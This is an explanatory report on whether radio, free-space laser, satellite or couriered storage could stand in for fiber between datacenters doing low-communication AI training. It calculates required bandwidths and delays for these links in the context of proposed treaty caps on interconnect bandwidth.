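# Radio, laser, satellite and shipped storage as substitutes for fiber between AI training sites

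## Why the link between training sites matters, and what fiber provides

Developers train a large AI model on thousands of specialized chips working together. Until recently, those chips sat in a single datacenter, connected by a fast internal network. That has begun to change, mainly because few places can supply one campus with enough electricity for a large training run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 among the models trained across several datacenters.

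Datacenters that train a model together have to exchange data, normally over optical fiber, strands of glass that carry data as pulses of light. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would limit how much data AI chips can exchange, so that nobody can join them into a larger training run than the agreement permits. A rule that capped only fiber would still let sites exchange data by radio, laser beams through the air, satellite, or storage drives carried by truck or plane. Whether any of these could replace fiber depends on how much data the training must move, how long it can wait for that data, and what a verifier (the national or international body that checks compliance with an agreement) would see.

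In what follows, a site is one datacenter, or a group of adjacent buildings, whose chips share a fast internal network.

### Weights, gradients and copies of a model

A language model consists of numbers called weights (or parameters), which determine what text it produces from a given input. Large models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. Training starts with weights that produce nonsense and improves them a little at a time. The chips run a batch of training text through the model, measure how far off its predictions were, and work out which way to nudge each weight to reduce the error. The resulting list of corrections, one number per weight, is the gradient. The chips use it to adjust the weights, then move on to the next batch. One such update inside a site is called an inner step, and a large run can take more than a million.

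To spread this work over several sites, developers mostly use data parallelism, in which each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of every batch. With two sites, each computes a gradient from its half of the text and sends it to the other. Both then apply the average of the two gradients to their copies. The copies stay identical, and the update is the same as a single datacenter would have made from the whole batch. If the sites skip the exchange, the copies drift apart, and the developer ends up with two models, each trained on half the data. Kryś and colleagues explain that if the sites exchange gradients less often without changing anything else, the copies diverge, the gradients go stale, and training suffers badly.

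Training can also be divided in other ways, such as giving each site some of the model's layers, but data parallelism is conceptually the simplest and has been tried over distance. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Google used it across neighboring buildings for Gemini 2.5, and the chipmaker NVIDIA tested a similar approach on a model with 340 billion weights in two datacenters 1,000 km apart.

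A gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so at 16 bits per entry a model with a trillion weights produces 16 trillion bits, or two terabytes, at every training step. Sending that much data over a slow link leaves expensive chips idle. Kryś and colleagues give the example of a site that needs 4 seconds to process a batch and 60 seconds to synchronize over the public internet, so its chips do useful work 6.25% of the time.

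Low-communication training addresses the problem by making exchanges rare. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many inner steps, perhaps several hundred, and the copies drift apart. Each site then sends the others the net change in its weights since the last exchange. The sites average these changes and apply the average to the weights they all started from, using a second update rule separate from the one for the inner steps. Every site resumes training from the result. Each such exchange and merge is a synchronization round, and the number of inner steps between two exchanges of the same weights is the synchronization interval, written H. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication).

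### What fiber provides

Long-distance fiber comes in pairs, with one strand for each direction. Each strand carries many colors of light, and each color is a separate channel. Epoch AI assumes 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second (Gbps) each, using standard equipment, which gives 51.2 terabits per second (Tbps) in each direction on a single pair. MAREA, a submarine cable across the Atlantic, has a total capacity of 200 Tbps, about as much as four such pairs.

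Digging accounts for most of the expense of laying fiber. Epoch AI's figure for laying cable underground is $53,314 per kilometer, from a 2023 industry survey. Prices have risen since. The Fiber Broadband Association, the trade group behind that survey, put the median American cost in 2025 at $18.00 per foot underground and $8.00 per foot on poles, or roughly $59,000 and $26,000 per kilometer. Each pair of fibers adds only about $57 per kilometer. Once the trench is paid for, a developer can therefore add another 51 Tbps of potential capacity for about a thousandth of what the trench cost, plus the equipment at the ends. In the United States, a developer may not need to dig, since earlier builders left large amounts of unused "dark" fiber in the ground.

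Epoch AI worked out a design for a 10-gigawatt training run spread across datacenters next to 23 gas power plants with spare capacity in the eastern half of the United States. A 4,800 km ring of fiber would connect the sites, which would train a model with 72 trillion weights in about 100 days. For comparison, Epoch AI gives 2 trillion weights for Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details it knew.

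The bandwidth needed depends on how long the sites can spend synchronizing after each batch. Epoch AI estimates that batches much larger than 1.1 billion tokens (word fragments) would bring little further benefit. Batches of that size would split the training text into about 1.8 million batches, so the sites must process one roughly every 5 seconds to finish in 100 days. Epoch AI allows synchronization to add at most 5% to the training time, or 250 milliseconds per batch.

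Within that quarter of a second, the sites add up their gradients by passing them around the ring. Each site cuts its gradient into pieces, and partial sums travel in both directions, with each site adding its own contribution before passing them on. The completed sums then keep travelling until every site has all of them. During one synchronization, each link carries about one full gradient in each direction, which here is about 1.1 petabits (1,100 terabits).

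The available time must cover two delays. Propagation delay, the time a signal takes to travel the distance, is 24 milliseconds over 4,800 km of fiber. Serialization delay, the time needed to push all the data through the link, is the amount of data divided by the link's speed, or about 190 milliseconds at 6 petabits per second (Pbps). The total of about 214 milliseconds fits within the available time. An ordinary business internet connection of 10 Gbps would be far too slow, because in one second it could carry the gradient of a model with at most 560 million weights.

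A 6 Pbps link has 30 times the capacity of MAREA and needs about 120 fiber pairs, but it costs little compared with the datacenters it connects. Epoch AI estimates about $290 million for the cable and $120 million for the switches, against some $90 billion to build the datacenters and $150 billion for the racks of chips inside them. Using the 2025 price for digging would add perhaps $30 million to the cable's cost, too little to affect the comparison. Getting construction permits across many states would probably be a bigger problem than the cost.

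Training over distance can require much less bandwidth than 6 Pbps. The figure is so high because this design synchronizes a very large model at every step and squeezes each exchange into a small fraction of the step. Spread evenly over the full 5 seconds, the same data would need about 0.23 Pbps. Epoch AI also chose pretraining, the phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, as a deliberate worst case. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, is easier to split among sites. A developer with unlimited fiber has little reason to reduce the bandwidth it uses, but one facing a cap would have a strong reason to do so.

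### Why someone might cap the link

Many proposals for governing AI would require approval for training runs above some threshold of computation, or forbid them. A developer can get around such a threshold by dividing one large run into several smaller workloads at different sites, each of which looks innocuous. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. The workloads produce a single model only if the sites can exchange updates, so limiting that exchange is a natural countermeasure.

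Such a limit could also leave everyday use of AI unaffected. When a finished model answers questions (inference), the copies on different servers don't need to exchange data; each takes in text and puts out text. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the bandwidth needed for training and inference with DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. Ordinary data-parallel training at ten seconds per step requires each copy to exchange on the order of 100 billion bytes per second, while a group of 72 chips serving the same model to users needs about a million. A cap between those two rates would block ordinary training but allow inference.

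They trace the idea to a 2024 report by Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND, which described a "Fixed Set" of chips with fast connections to one another and poor ones to everything else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the same arrangement and a looser alternative, an adjustable cap on the total bandwidth between chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart think inspectors and cameras could confirm limits on connections between groups of chips within a year or two of development. They warn, however, that advances in distributed training may make the approach ineffective.

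All of this is still at the proposal stage. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight schemes for international AI agreements and found that five included restrictions on bandwidth or latency. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype ran on two servers with four chips in total, and they say the servers' operator could trivially fake the prototype's readings.

Most of these limits would apply inside datacenters, between servers or groups of servers. Capping the fiber between datacenters would extend the same logic to links between sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, a news article that draws on the compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, argues that even a developer with many small, inconspicuous sites would have to join them with huge amounts of fiber, and that construction on that scale is easy to track.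 That would make a cap attractive in practice, but the argument holds only as long as the sites need that much fiber, rather than less or none.

The most concrete threshold for the link is 25 Gbit/s, from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. The treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would require every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips to be in a declared, monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the combined bandwidth between their host machines exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". A faster link can therefore bring chips under monitoring, but the draft does not cap fiber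 itself. Scher and colleagues present the text as an example and its thresholds as best guesses.

They chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside datacenters, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident, and because they hoped it was slow enough to make training across unmonitored clusters difficult. It is one thirty-second of the capacity of a single 800 Gbit/s fiber channel. The reference model here has a trillion weights and an inner step of ten seconds. If its sites synchronized at every step over a 25 Gbit/s link, they would compute for ten seconds and then wait almost eleven minutes for the gradient to transfer. The threshold therefore makes ordinary data-parallel training across sites difficult, but it may not do the same for low-communication training.

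The clause about joint workloads does not specify a medium. On any natural reading, two groups of chips that train one model over a laser beam, or by swapping drives, are networked to perform workloads together, however slow the link. A treaty with this wording would therefore leave no legal gap for radio or satellite links, but MIRI concedes that it could still be hard to enforce. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers an evader who hides thousands of chips in small groups, each below the reporting threshold, and denies everything if inspectors find one. In response, MIRI added the memory limit to the definition, which it estimates would nearly double the evader's costs and require five times as many hiding places.

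### The argument against a cap on fiber alone

A rule that named only fiber would be weaker than MIRI's wording, and the case against it has four premises:

1. Low-communication training needs only a modest required rate, meaning the average number of bits per second that a site must send, and also receive, for the training to keep pace.
2. Some channel other than fiber can sustain that rate over the distance between the sites, averaged over days and with outages included.
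3. The delay of that channel does not spoil the training.
4. A verifier would not notice the channel, or would not connect it with AI training.

A developer could therefore comply with a cap that covered only fiber and still train across sites.

The premises must all hold for the same channel and the same training method. The developer gains nothing if one channel is fast enough and only a different one is hard enough to detect. Meeting one premise can also make another harder to meet. A longer synchronization interval lowers the required rate, which helps with the second premise, but it lets the copies drift for longer, which makes the third harder to meet. Extra equipment raises capacity but gives the verifier more to find. Where a treaty already forbids joint training over any medium, the fourth premise matters most, because the developer breaks the rule whichever channel it uses and can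 only try to avoid detection.

Four channels could replace fiber. Microwave and millimeter-wave radio links send data between antennas in sight of each other, usually on towers or rooftops, and a long route chains many such hops. Free-space optics does the same with a narrow laser beam through open air. Satellites relay data between ground stations from low, medium or geostationary orbit (LEO, MEO and GEO), with a delay that grows with altitude. Couriers can also carry updates between sites on storage drives, by road or air, which moves a lot of data at once but delays training by hours or days.

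## How much data the sites must exchange

The argument against capping only fiber starts from the premise that low-communication training needs only a modest data rate between sites. For the reference model, with a trillion weights and ten-second inner steps, the required rate ranges from 1.6 terabits per second for ordinary data-parallel training to about 0.2 gigabits per second with the most aggressive compression. Fiber can easily carry either, but the training method largely determines which other channels are worth considering.

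### Calculating the required rate

Suppose two sites exchange updates every H inner steps, and each step takes t seconds. From one exchange to the next, a site has H × t seconds. In that time it must send one number for each of the model's N weights. If each number takes up b bits, the site's payload (the data it sends in one synchronization round, after compression) is N × b bits. Dividing the payload by the available time gives the required rate:

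R = N × b / (H × t)

The other site sends just as much in return, so the link has to carry R in each direction.

The rate rises with model size and falls as the interval gets longer. It also rises when a developer adds chips to a site, because more chips finish a step sooner and the same payload has less time to cross the link.

R is an average, so a link of exactly that speed would have to be busy all the time. That works only if the sites keep training while the data travels. In the original version of DiLoCo they stop and wait, so the link sits idle for most of the interval and then has to deliver the whole payload quickly. With the reference model, 4 bits per weight and H = 24, the sites exchange 500 gigabytes every four minutes, an average of 17 Gbps. If they stop for each exchange and wait at most 12 seconds, or 5% of the computing time, they need a link of 333 Gbps, twenty times the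 average.

Adding sites increases traffic by an amount that depends on the network's layout. In a ring of D sites, each site passes on partial sums and then completed ones, sending 2(D − 1)/D payloads per round. That is one payload for two sites, 1.75 for eight, and always less than two. Epoch AI's 23-site ring needs only about one payload per link in each direction because it sends half of the data each way around. With a central server, each site sends one payload and receives one, but the server's connection has to carry the traffic of every site. If every site sends its update separately to every other site, each one receives D − 1 payloads, or seven when there are eight sites.

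### Four reference rates

The formula gives four rates for the reference model at two sites, and these are the benchmarks for any substitute channel. The last column shows the rates for the same methods with ten trillion weights and the same step time.

| Method | Bits per weight | Inner steps between exchanges (H) | Payload | Required rate | With ten trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 16 | 1 | 2 TB | 1.6 Tbps | 16 Tbps |
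| Low-communication, short interval | 4 | 24 | 500 GB | 17 Gbps | 167 Gbps |
| Low-communication, longer interval | 4 | 100 | 500 GB | 4 Gbps | 40 Gbps |
| Longer interval, heavy compression | 0.22 | 100 | 27 GB | 0.2 Gbps | 2.2 Gbps |

Three of the four reference rates are below the 25 Gbit/s threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. For a model with ten trillion weights, only the heavily compressed version is below the threshold.

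The ten-second step is a reasonable assumption. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) estimates steps of 20.1 seconds for DeepSeek-V3 and 26.9 seconds for the 405-billion-weight Llama, while Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design has steps of about 5 seconds.

The figure of 0.22 bits per weight comes from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which describes compressing the updates of a 72-billion-weight model more than 146-fold from 32 bits per weight. The reduction is 73-fold compared with the 16 bits that developers normally use for gradients, and 18-fold compared with 4 bits.

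### How each saving works

Exchanging updates less often reduces traffic the most. The net change to the model's weights over 100 steps takes up no more space than a single gradient, so exchanging every 100 steps instead of every step cuts traffic 100-fold. The sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which limits how long the interval can be.

Models lose little quality when sites exchange updates at moderate intervals. Douillard and colleagues, at Google, trained models of up to 4 billion weights on two replicas (separately trained copies, each standing in for a site) and compared their final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. With a billion weights, ordinary data parallelism reached a loss of 2.49, while their method reached 2.48 with H = 30 and 2.50 with H = 100. The gap at H = 100 shrank as the models grew, from 0.05 with 35 million weights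 (3.51 against 3.56) to 0.01 with 4 billion (2.25 against 2.26).

Their method, Streaming DiLoCo, also lowers the peaks in traffic. It divides the weights into fragments of a few layers each and synchronizes the fragments at different times. With H = 100 and two fragments, the sites would exchange one fragment at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the other at steps 150, 250 and so on. They would still exchange each weight every 100 steps, so the total traffic stays the same, but it comes in smaller, more frequent bursts. The billion-weight model has 24 layers, and with three layers per fragment, its peak fell eightfold. The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result a step or more later.

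Quantization, or storing each number with fewer bits, reduces the amount of data sent. Streaming DiLoCo sends each change as a 4-bit number, with one bit for the sign and three for an exponent. This rounds each change to a power of two, yet Douillard and colleagues found no loss of quality. Only the data in transit is rounded, and the chips inside each site still compute gradients and add up the incoming updates at 32 bits.

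With H = 100 and 4-bit updates, training the billion-weight model on 25 billion tokens took 1.10 terabytes of traffic, against 441 terabytes for data parallelism. The longer interval between exchanges reduced traffic by a factor of 100 and the shorter numbers by a further factor of 4, for a 400-fold reduction overall. Over a 1 Gbps link, training would take an estimated 109 hours with data parallelism and 53 minutes with Streaming DiLoCo, compared with 40 minutes if communication took no time. The final loss was 2.67 with data parallelism and 2.66 with Streaming DiLoCo.

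Going below 4 bits is harder. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) reports a test on a model with 2 billion weights. Moving from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by 0.09%, but moving to 2 bits raised it by 32% and moving to 1 bit raised it by 83%.

Another approach, sparsification, sends only the largest changes. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) developed SparseLoCo, the version that Covenant-72B uses, in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. It divides the weights into blocks of 4,096. In the Covenant-72B settings, a site picks the 64 largest changes in each block and sends each one's position in the block, which takes 12 bits, and its value, rounded to 2 bits. That comes to 64 × 14 = 896 bits per block, or 0.22 bits per weight. Sending the whole block at 32 bits per weight would take 131,072 bits.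 A more efficient encoding could in theory shrink each position to about 7.4 bits and cut the total by a third, but Lidin and colleagues found that it slowed things down too much.

Throwing away 98% of the changes would normally ruin the training, and Douillard and colleagues found that setting values to zero hurt much more than rounding them. SparseLoCo avoids this with error feedback, in which each site keeps a store of everything it has not sent, including rounding errors. After each interval, the site shrinks the store by 5%, adds the new changes, and picks the largest entries from the sum to send. If a weight moves a little in the same direction every round, its changes build up in the store until they are large enough to be sent.

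Each site's store can also replace the shared momentum in DiLoCo's rule for merging updates, which carries part of the previous merged updates into each new one. Sarfi and colleagues found that this replacement worked well, while simply adding sparsification to DiLoCo worked badly. In their tests with 512 million weights, eight workers and H = 15, data parallelism reached a loss of 2.69 and DiLoCo 2.76. SparseLoCo reached 2.70 when sending 3% of the entries and 2.79 when sending 0.8%. The 3% version sent 17 megabytes in each of 163 exchanges, while data parallelism sent about a gigabyte in each of 2,445. Error feedback probably also explains why SparseLoCo can use 2-bit values when Decoupled DiLoCo could not.

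Sparse updates need more download bandwidth as the number of sites grows. Each site picks different entries, so the sum of two updates is nearly twice as large as either one, and passing sums around a ring saves little bandwidth. In practice every site downloads every other site's update. With two sites this makes no difference, but with eight, each site has to receive 1.5 Gbps while still sending only 0.2 Gbps.

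### Decoupled DiLoCo

Google's newer system, Decoupled DiLoCo, replaces the bursts with a nearly steady stream. It divides the weights into 24 fragments of roughly equal size and sets H to 24, so each site sends one fragment at every step. Each learner, a group of chips with its own copy of the model, sends its fragments to a program called the syncer. The syncer merges the learners' fragments and returns the result about two steps later, while the learners keep training. For the reference model, a fragment at 4 bits per weight would be about 21 gigabytes, which a 17 Gbps link could carry in ten seconds.

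The Decoupled DiLoCo Team simulated the bandwidth needed to keep chips computing 95% of the time while training a model with 5 billion weights. With one-second steps and eight datacenters, data parallelism needed 198 Gbps, while Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit updates needed 0.84 Gbps, about 235 times less. With two datacenters, the figures were 113 and 0.49 Gbps. Exchanging updates less often reduces the bandwidth by a factor of 24, and using smaller numbers reduces it by another factor of 4, for a combined factor of 96. Most of the remaining reduction comes from continuing to train during the transfer, whereas data parallelism has to fit much of its exchange into short pauses.

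For the same model and two datacenters, the formula gives 5 billion × 4 / (24 × 1), or 0.83 Gbps, compared with 0.49 in the simulation. For eight datacenters in a ring, the formula's result is multiplied by 1.75, which gives 1.46 Gbps, compared with 0.84 in the simulation. The formula is therefore about 70% too high in both cases. The 0.83 and 0.84 are close only by coincidence, since they apply to different numbers of datacenters.

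In other cases the formula's estimate is too low. For a model with 100 billion weights, 4-bit updates, H = 100 and steps of 4.9 seconds, the formula gives 0.82 Gbps, while the Streaming DiLoCo simulation needed 1.1 Gbps to keep chips busy 95% of the time. For DeepSeek-V3 the formula gives 1.3 Gbps, while the simulation needed about 4 Gbps to keep the chips almost fully busy. Streaming DiLoCo's traffic still comes in bursts, which probably explains the difference. For large models the formula seems accurate to within a factor of three, so a cautious developer would want a link two or three times faster than the average rate.

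Google has also used the system to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2–5 Gbps (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). Training ran more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team concede that this comparison is somewhat contrived, because nobody would attempt conventional training over such distances without first arranging more bandwidth. Each exchange fit within one training step, so the eight learners ran about as fast as they did inside a single datacenter, which is a more telling result.

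### Covenant-72B

The largest model so far trained this way over ordinary internet connections is Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues let anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips join, and a blockchain-based system scored the contributions and paid for them. An average of 16.9 participants, and up to 20, contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Each participant trained alone for 20 minutes (30 inner steps), uploaded its compressed update to cloud storage, and downloaded everyone else's. Training used about 1.1 trillion tokens.

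Covenant-72B performed roughly as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally in 2023 on 2 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%. The two models differ in training data and recipe, so this is weak evidence about how much distributed training itself lowers a model's quality. It suggests, though, that heavy compression does not severely damage a model of this size.

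Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing. They give the 70-second average for connections limited to 110 Mbps for uploads and 500 Mbps for downloads, which is hard to reconcile with the size of the updates. At 0.22 bits per weight, an update is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 Mbps takes more than two minutes, and downloading 19 others at 500 Mbps takes ten minutes. The participants' connections were presumably faster than the stated limits.

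The average rates are more informative because they depend only on the size of the updates and the length of the interval. Each participant had to send 2 gigabytes about every 20 minutes, which is 13 Mbps, and receive about 250 Mbps. A good home connection could handle that if training continued during the transfer.

Covenant-72B used H = 30. With the same interval and compression, the reference model would need 0.73 Gbps. The 0.2 Gbps rate assumes that this compression still works when the interval is more than three times as long. Sarfi and colleagues report that SparseLoCo keeps its advantage over DiLoCo at longer intervals, but the largest model they tested had 2 billion weights.

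### Larger models

A model ten times larger has a payload ten times larger, but the required data rate grows tenfold only if the step time stays the same.

If the number of chips grows more slowly than the computation in each training step, steps take longer and the link has more time to transfer data. Douillard and colleagues simulated models with 1, 10 and 100 billion weights, with steps of 0.1, 0.8 and 4.9 seconds. The bandwidth needed to keep chips busy 95% of the time fell from 2.0 to 1.4 to 1.1 Gbps, even though the amount of data to send grew a hundredfold.

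A developer with a fixed deadline faces the opposite trend. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes that a model with ten times as many weights also learns from ten times as much text, and therefore needs a hundred times as much computation. To finish in the same number of days, the developer needs a hundred times the computing power. Batches grow too, but more slowly, so each step takes about a fifth as long. By that logic, moving from one trillion weights to ten would raise the required rate about fiftyfold, from 4 Gbps to 200 Gbps. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, with 72 trillion weights and five-second steps, would need an average of 576 Gbps even with 4-bit updates and H = 100.

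Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 35 billion of them for any one token. The computation depends on the smaller number, but the payload depends on the larger one because training changes all of the weights over many steps. Douillard and colleagues count all 671 billion in their simulation. A mixture of experts therefore needs more bandwidth than a conventional model for the same amount of computation. Researchers have experimented with placing different experts at different sites, which could reduce the payload, but the reference rates assume that every site has a complete copy of the model.

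### The cost of adding sites

Low-communication training gets less efficient as the number of sites grows. Each site's update reflects only its own share of the text, and the updates point in nearly unrelated directions, so averaging them cancels much of their length. With eight sites, the average is about a third as long as a typical individual update.

Drawing on experiments by Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates that eight sites using DiLoCo need about 50% more computation than one site to produce an equally good model. If the requirement keeps growing at the same rate, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as one. That rate implies an increase of roughly 14% each time the number of sites doubles, so a developer with two or four large sites would need far less extra computation than a network of volunteers.

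Newer methods may have reduced this penalty. Decoupled DiLoCo averages the lengths and directions of the updates separately, so that the merged update keeps its full length. With 16 learners, this raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found no clear drop in quality going from two learners to eight, and a slight one at 16. But benchmark scores are noisy and can easily hide a difference in efficiency that would be clear in the loss.

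All of these experiments are far smaller than a frontier training run. The main Decoupled DiLoCo tests used dense models with at most 9 billion weights and mixture-of-experts models with up to 3.8 billion active weights. The reference model is 14 times the size of Covenant-72B, the largest model in these experiments. The gap in computation is wider. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as Grok 4. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, which is within the range Epoch AI gave for those earlier models.

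That gap is mostly due to a lack of chips. Epoch AI thinks that frontier-scale runs are technically feasible and that bandwidth is unlikely to limit such training soon, but that volunteer networks will not gather enough computing power this decade. A large developer trying to get around a cap on fiber would already have the chips, so its open question is whether methods that work with 72 billion weights still work with a trillion. The gap between Streaming DiLoCo and data parallelism narrows as models grow, which is encouraging, but nobody has published a test anywhere near a trillion weights.

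### Reinforcement learning

The formula describes pretraining, in which every site changes the weights and needs the other sites' changes. Reinforcement learning is easier to split because most of the work is generating attempts, which a site can do without modifying its copy of the model. Only the site that computes the updates needs to change the weights, and it then sends the new version to the other sites.

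*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a system that works this way. Machines around the world generated attempts at reasoning problems, other machines checked that the attempts came from the right model, and a group of training machines used the results to update the weights. The training machines then sent the new weights through a tree of relay servers, so they did not have to send a separate copy to each recipient. According to Epoch AI, the project coordinated more than 800 machines to train a model with 32 billion weights, and the machines generating attempts used four times as much computing power as the training machines.

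In asynchronous reinforcement learning, machines keep generating outputs with old weights, often two to five updates behind, while new ones are being sent. *INTELLECT-2* reports that this removed the communication bottleneck entirely.

Nearly all the traffic between sites therefore goes one way. A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, so a site that received a new version every hour would need to download at 4.4 Gbps. Uploading 10,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, at four bytes per token, would send only 0.4 gigabytes back. A channel with fast downloads and slow uploads could do well here, although it would do badly in pretraining.

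### Why average capacity matters more than reliability

Radio, laser and satellite links all suffer interruptions. How much that matters depends on what the training does when an exchange fails.

In the original DiLoCo, every site has to take part in every exchange, so one broken link stops the whole run. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) explains that ignoring failed exchanges can make training unstable, because DiLoCo relies on successful ones to bring the copies of the model back together. It proposes a method that accepts approximate synchronization, which keeps the copies close but not identical.

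Decoupled DiLoCo drops the requirement that every learner take part. The syncer can merge updates from a minimum number of learners, which can be as low as one, and waits briefly for others if there is time to spare. When a missing learner returns, it gets the latest version of each fragment in turn and is soon up to date.

The Decoupled DiLoCo Team tested this by simulating 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, which meant one failure about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 58% for data parallelism, even when data parallelism could drop failed chips and continue. The 5-billion-weight model trained under these conditions scored 69.8 on text benchmarks, the same as without failures. The simulation included failed chips but not failed links. A broken link has much the same effect on the syncer, which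 stops receiving one learner's fragments, but it affects the learner less because its chips can keep training.

Missed exchanges also do not create a backlog. A site that misses three rounds sends a single net change covering the longer interval when the link returns, and that change is the same size as any other payload.

A link should therefore be judged by its sustained capacity, the average rate it delivers over days, including outages. A 10 Gbps link that fails a fifth of the time has a sustained capacity of 8 Gbps, twice the required 4 Gbps. A telephone company would not accept such a link, because carriers often aim for an availability (the share of time a link works at its stated speed) of 99.999%, or about five minutes of outage a year.

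After a long outage, the returning site's copy of the model may have drifted too far to merge, so the site must replace it. In Decoupled DiLoCo, another learner sends the site a full copy of the weights and the training algorithm's running averages, which is three numbers per weight in all. At 16 bits each, that is 6 terabytes for the reference model. The transfer would take 48 minutes at 17 Gbps, more than three hours at 4 Gbps, and about two and a half days at 0.2 Gbps. A developer who picked the slowest link that could keep up with training would therefore recover slowly from a long outage.

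## How much delay the training tolerates

A channel can meet the required rate and still deliver updates late. Discussions of network "latency" often mix up three causes of delay. Propagation delay depends on route length, and serialization delay depends on payload size and link speed. The third is the wait between synchronization rounds, which the developer sets by choosing H, regardless of link quality.

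For the reference model at 4 bits per weight, the payload is 0.5 terabytes, or 4 trillion bits, which a 10 Gbps link takes 400 seconds to send. With H = 100, the sites exchange updates every 1,000 seconds, so the transfer takes up 40% of the interval. If the link runs over 1,000 km of glass, the distance adds 5 milliseconds. Doubling the link's speed would therefore save 200 seconds per round, compared with 2.5 milliseconds from halving the distance.

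### Propagation delay by channel

Light and radio waves cover a kilometer of air in about 3.3 microseconds. Glass slows light by about a third, so a kilometer of fiber takes about 5 microseconds. Cables also follow roads, railways and coastlines, so the table includes an illustrative fiber route 30% longer than the straight line.

The satellite delay is the length of the path up and down divided by the speed of light. The table assumes altitudes of 550 km for LEO, 8,000 km for MEO and 35,786 km for GEO. If the sites are 1,000 km apart, a LEO satellite halfway between them is about 760 km from each. If they are 5,000 km apart, a single LEO satellite would be almost on the horizon at both ends, so the signal goes up 550 km, along a chain of satellites for about 5,400 km, and back down.

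| Channel | Path for 1,000 km | One-way delay | Path for 5,000 km | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiber, straight | 1,000 km | 5 ms | 5,000 km | 25 ms |
| Fiber, 30% detour | 1,300 km | 6.5 ms | 6,500 km | 33 ms |
| Radio or laser through air | 1,000 km | 3.3 ms | 5,000 km | 17 ms |
| LEO satellite | 1,500 km | 5 ms | 6,500 km | 22 ms |
| MEO satellite | 16,100 km | 54 ms | 17,700 km | 59 ms |
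| GEO satellite | 71,600 km | 239 ms | 72,700 km | 243 ms |

These are minimums, since equipment along the way adds a little delay. The GEO figures are for sites near the equator, directly below the satellite. At high latitudes the delay can reach about 280 ms.

Financial traders pay a lot for the 1.7 milliseconds that microwave saves over fiber on a 1,000 km route. When a price changes on an exchange in one city, related prices in another city soon follow. The first trader to get the news there can buy at the old price, and the second gets nothing, so even a tiny lead is valuable. An order is only a few hundred bytes long, so it has almost no serialization delay, and most of its total delay comes from distance.

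Delay matters little in low-communication training. A run of a million ten-second steps lasts about 116 days, and if the sites synchronize every 100 steps (H = 100), it has 10,000 synchronization rounds. Even if the sites stopped and waited for every exchange, microwave would save 17 seconds over the whole run compared with fiber, and a GEO satellite would add about 40 minutes. More sites multiply the delay. In a ring of eight, data makes 14 trips in a row, but over GEO this takes only 3.4 seconds per round.

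Propagation delay matters more when sites synchronize at every step and have little time to do it. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design allows 250 milliseconds per exchange, and one GEO trip would use nearly all of that. A long delay can also reduce a link's throughput, because common transfer protocols pause when too much data is awaiting confirmation. To avoid this, a sender using a 10 Gbps GEO link has to keep about 600 megabytes in transit, which requires enough memory and suitable software settings.

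### Training while the data travels

Serialization delay is much larger, but a site can hide it by training during the transfer. Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *LACCO*, measured the benefit with four workers (the separately trained copies) and a model with 500 million weights. Thirty inner steps took 51.6 seconds, and exchanging updates at 0.5 Gbps took another 49.4. Each round took 101 seconds with ordinary DiLoCo, which stops training for the exchange, and 54 seconds with their method, which keeps training. At 5 Gbps the exchange took about 5 seconds, so the gain shrank to 7%.

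Overlapping transfers with training does not lower the required rate, since each transfer still has to finish before the next one is due. It also means that each site receives the merged update after further training has changed its copy of the model, so the update is based on an older version.

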